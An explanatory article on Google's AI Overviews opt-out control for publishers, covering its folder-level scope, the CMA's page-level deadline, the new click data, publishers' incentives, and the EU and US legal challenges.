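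Google began acting on site owners' choices on 17 June, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls*. At the time, only UK sites had the switch. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* that Google extended it to all owners worldwide on 31 August.

According to Google's help page, a site owner can set the switch for a single folder by registering that folder in Search Console, contrary to PPC Land's report that the switch works only for a whole domain. The setting applies to everything in the folder. A vet, for example, could withdraw a folder of advice articles and leave in the pages with the clinic's address and opening hours. A folder without its own setting follows the setting of the site above it.

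Google has until 3 March 2027 to let owners exclude single pages. It told the CMA that this would require constant recrawling, which would be costly for Google and publishers. The CMA had seen no evidence that more crawling was necessary, but it allowed nine months for the engineering work. With page-level control, a newspaper that keeps all its articles in one folder could withhold its investigations and leave its sports results available. A publisher could also withdraw a random half of its articles and compare their visits with those of the other half. This would be a more reliable test than comparing two folders, which usually contain different kinds of article.

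### What does the switch leave out?

Opting out of AI Overviews does not stop Google from training its models on a site's pages. Google tells owners who want to prevent that to use Google-Extended, a separate setting that it says also limits training of the models behind AI Overviews. A publisher that wants to stay out of both the summaries and the training has to use both settings.

Google can also still use the pages in ordinary Search, for example to improve how its systems understand language. The switch does not override an owner's participation in Google's advertising or in Merchant Center, which shops use to send Google their product data. A pet shop could therefore withdraw its articles about pet carriers and still leave its product listings available to Google.

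NewzDash, which tracks news sites' visibility in Search, found Top Stories carousels inside AI Overviews for trending news searches in the United States. Search Engine Journal points out that news publishers opting out of AI could also be opting out of Top Stories. These carousels consist of links to news articles, so they are probably more valuable to a newspaper than a small citation beside a sentence.

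### Has anyone opted out?

Google has not published a count of the sites that have opted out, and no publisher appears to have reported what happened to its traffic afterwards. The CMA requires Google to report every six months in the first year on how publishers use each control, and these reports may include a count. The CMA expects Google to publish a summary or a non-confidential version, but this could leave out the numbers.

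Most public evidence of how publishers have responded comes from interviews. Abu-Fadel quotes Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, as saying "Everyone is holding off." Josh Muncke of The Economist Group said his team had not yet tested the switch. Carly Steven of the Daily Mail said being where users are still mattered. These are large or specialised publishers, and thousands of smaller sites could have opted out without anyone reporting it.

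They waited mainly because they lacked data. From June, Google showed site owners how often their pages appeared in its AI features but not how many people clicked, so publishers could not estimate what they would lose by opting out. Dicker expected the click figures to arrive just before Black Friday, when few shopping sites would want to risk an experiment.

According to *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026), Google added the clicks and click-through rates on 1 December, after Black Friday and two days before the British deadline. A site can use these figures to estimate how many visits it would lose by leaving AI features, but not how many readers would click its ordinary link instead. If it receives 10,000 visits a month from Google and 300 come from AI features, it can expect to lose about 300.

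The British rules also require Google to identify which visits come from its AI features, so that publishers can track what those readers do on their sites. Google opposed this, arguing that most publishers could already judge the quality of their visits. With this information, publishers could directly test Reid's claim that AI Overviews send more interested readers, by comparing how long these readers stay, or how many subscribe, with the figures for readers from ordinary results.

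### Why is it hard to leave alone?

A publisher that opts out gives up its citations in a service with more than 2.5 billion monthly users, while the summaries continue to appear above its ordinary links. Google warns on its help page that content from other sites will still be available and "may appear similar to yours". An opinion article in Search Engine Land argues that if Expedia, a travel booking site, opted out, people would still plan holidays and Google would show them another company.

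Agarwal and Sen's click rates for the first organic result, with and without a summary above it, give a rough idea of how many clicks a site loses to the summary. Suppose a vet's website is the first result and also gets 10 clicks per 1,000 searches (an invented figure) from a link inside the summary.

| What happens | Clicks to the vet's site per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|
| The vet stays in | 130 |
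| Only the vet leaves, and Google summarises other sites | 120 |
| So many sites leave that Google shows no summary | 230 |

The vet would gain 100 clicks if enough websites withdrew together, but would lose 10 by withdrawing alone. Competing sites face the same choice, so all of them may stay even if their owners would all prefer the summary to disappear. Google says it shows a summary only when it is confident of the quality, so a large enough withdrawal could in principle make summaries appear less often, though no single site can do this for a common question.

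The calculation is different for a publisher with exclusive information. If a local newspaper has the only report of a council meeting, Google may be unable to answer a question about the meeting without that page. This advantage may not last, because another site can rewrite the report and stay available to Google.

A publisher that keeps its pages out of AI Overviews may also lose less than the number of users suggests, because people in Pew's study rarely clicked the cited sources. The immediate loss of visits could be small for many sites, but the loss of visibility is harder to put a value on. A newspaper may want readers to see its name even when they don't click, while a site that advertisers pay for each visit has less reason to care.

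Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* criticised the arrangement in June for the lack of data, the nine-month delay and the decision to include every site by default. The first two complaints now apply less, since Google released the main switch within three months and has added click figures. But sites are still included by default, so those whose owners never open Search Console remain in the summaries, which gives Google far more pages than it would have if it had to ask permission.

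### Will Google pay publishers?

The CMA hopes being able to opt out will help publishers negotiate payment. Several publishers doubted this during its consultation and asked the CMA to speed up work on fair terms. It decided to see how the controls work first, and said it would bring forward further measures if necessary.

Google's agreements with some publishers may remove the bargaining power that the opt-out switch was meant to provide. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that publishers with the new deals cannot opt out of AI indexing. A publisher may reasonably accept that condition for enough money, but each one that signs gives Google more material for its summaries and less need for the publishers that refuse.

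David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers on AI standards, thinks Google is trying to send publishers just enough visits that they choose to stay in AI Overviews. Google has been making links in its AI features more prominent, which fits both his theory and Google's own explanation that it wants to help people find good websites.

### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened a formal investigation of Google in December 2025. It is examining whether Google uses pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying publishers appropriately, and without letting them opt out and still appear in Search.

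The Independent Publishers Alliance had filed an antitrust complaint with the Commission in mid-2025. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the alliance argued that publishers lost visits, readers and revenue because of AI Overviews, and that most could not keep their pages out of the feature without leaving Google Search.

The investigation was still open in June 2026, when the CMA listed it among the foreign developments it would follow. The Commission has no legal deadline for finishing such a case. Google's worldwide switch partly addresses the complaint that publishers could not refuse, but leaves open whether Google should have paid them.

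### Lawsuits in the United States

Chegg, an American company that sells study help, sued Google over AI Overviews in February 2025. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard, followed in September. Both rely mainly on antitrust law. They argue that websites cannot do without Google's search traffic, and that Google uses this dependence to get their work for its summaries without paying. The summaries then compete with the websites for the same readers. A federal judge had ruled in August 2024, in the US government's case, that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in general search.

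Google calls the lawsuits meritless and argues that AI Overviews helps users and leads them to more websites. It made the same argument in its June post for website owners.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment supports the publishers' claim that AI Overviews reduce visits to their sites, and it found no gain in users' satisfaction. But a company doesn't break antitrust law just by taking customers from others with a better product, so the publishers also need to show that Google used its power over search to make them supply the material for AI Overviews.

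The publishers' legal challenges had stalled in court by late October 2026, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The switch could help Google argue that publishers now take part by choice. That argument is weaker for the period from May 2024 to August 2026, when most American publishers could not keep a normal listing in Google Search without also letting AI Overviews use their pages.
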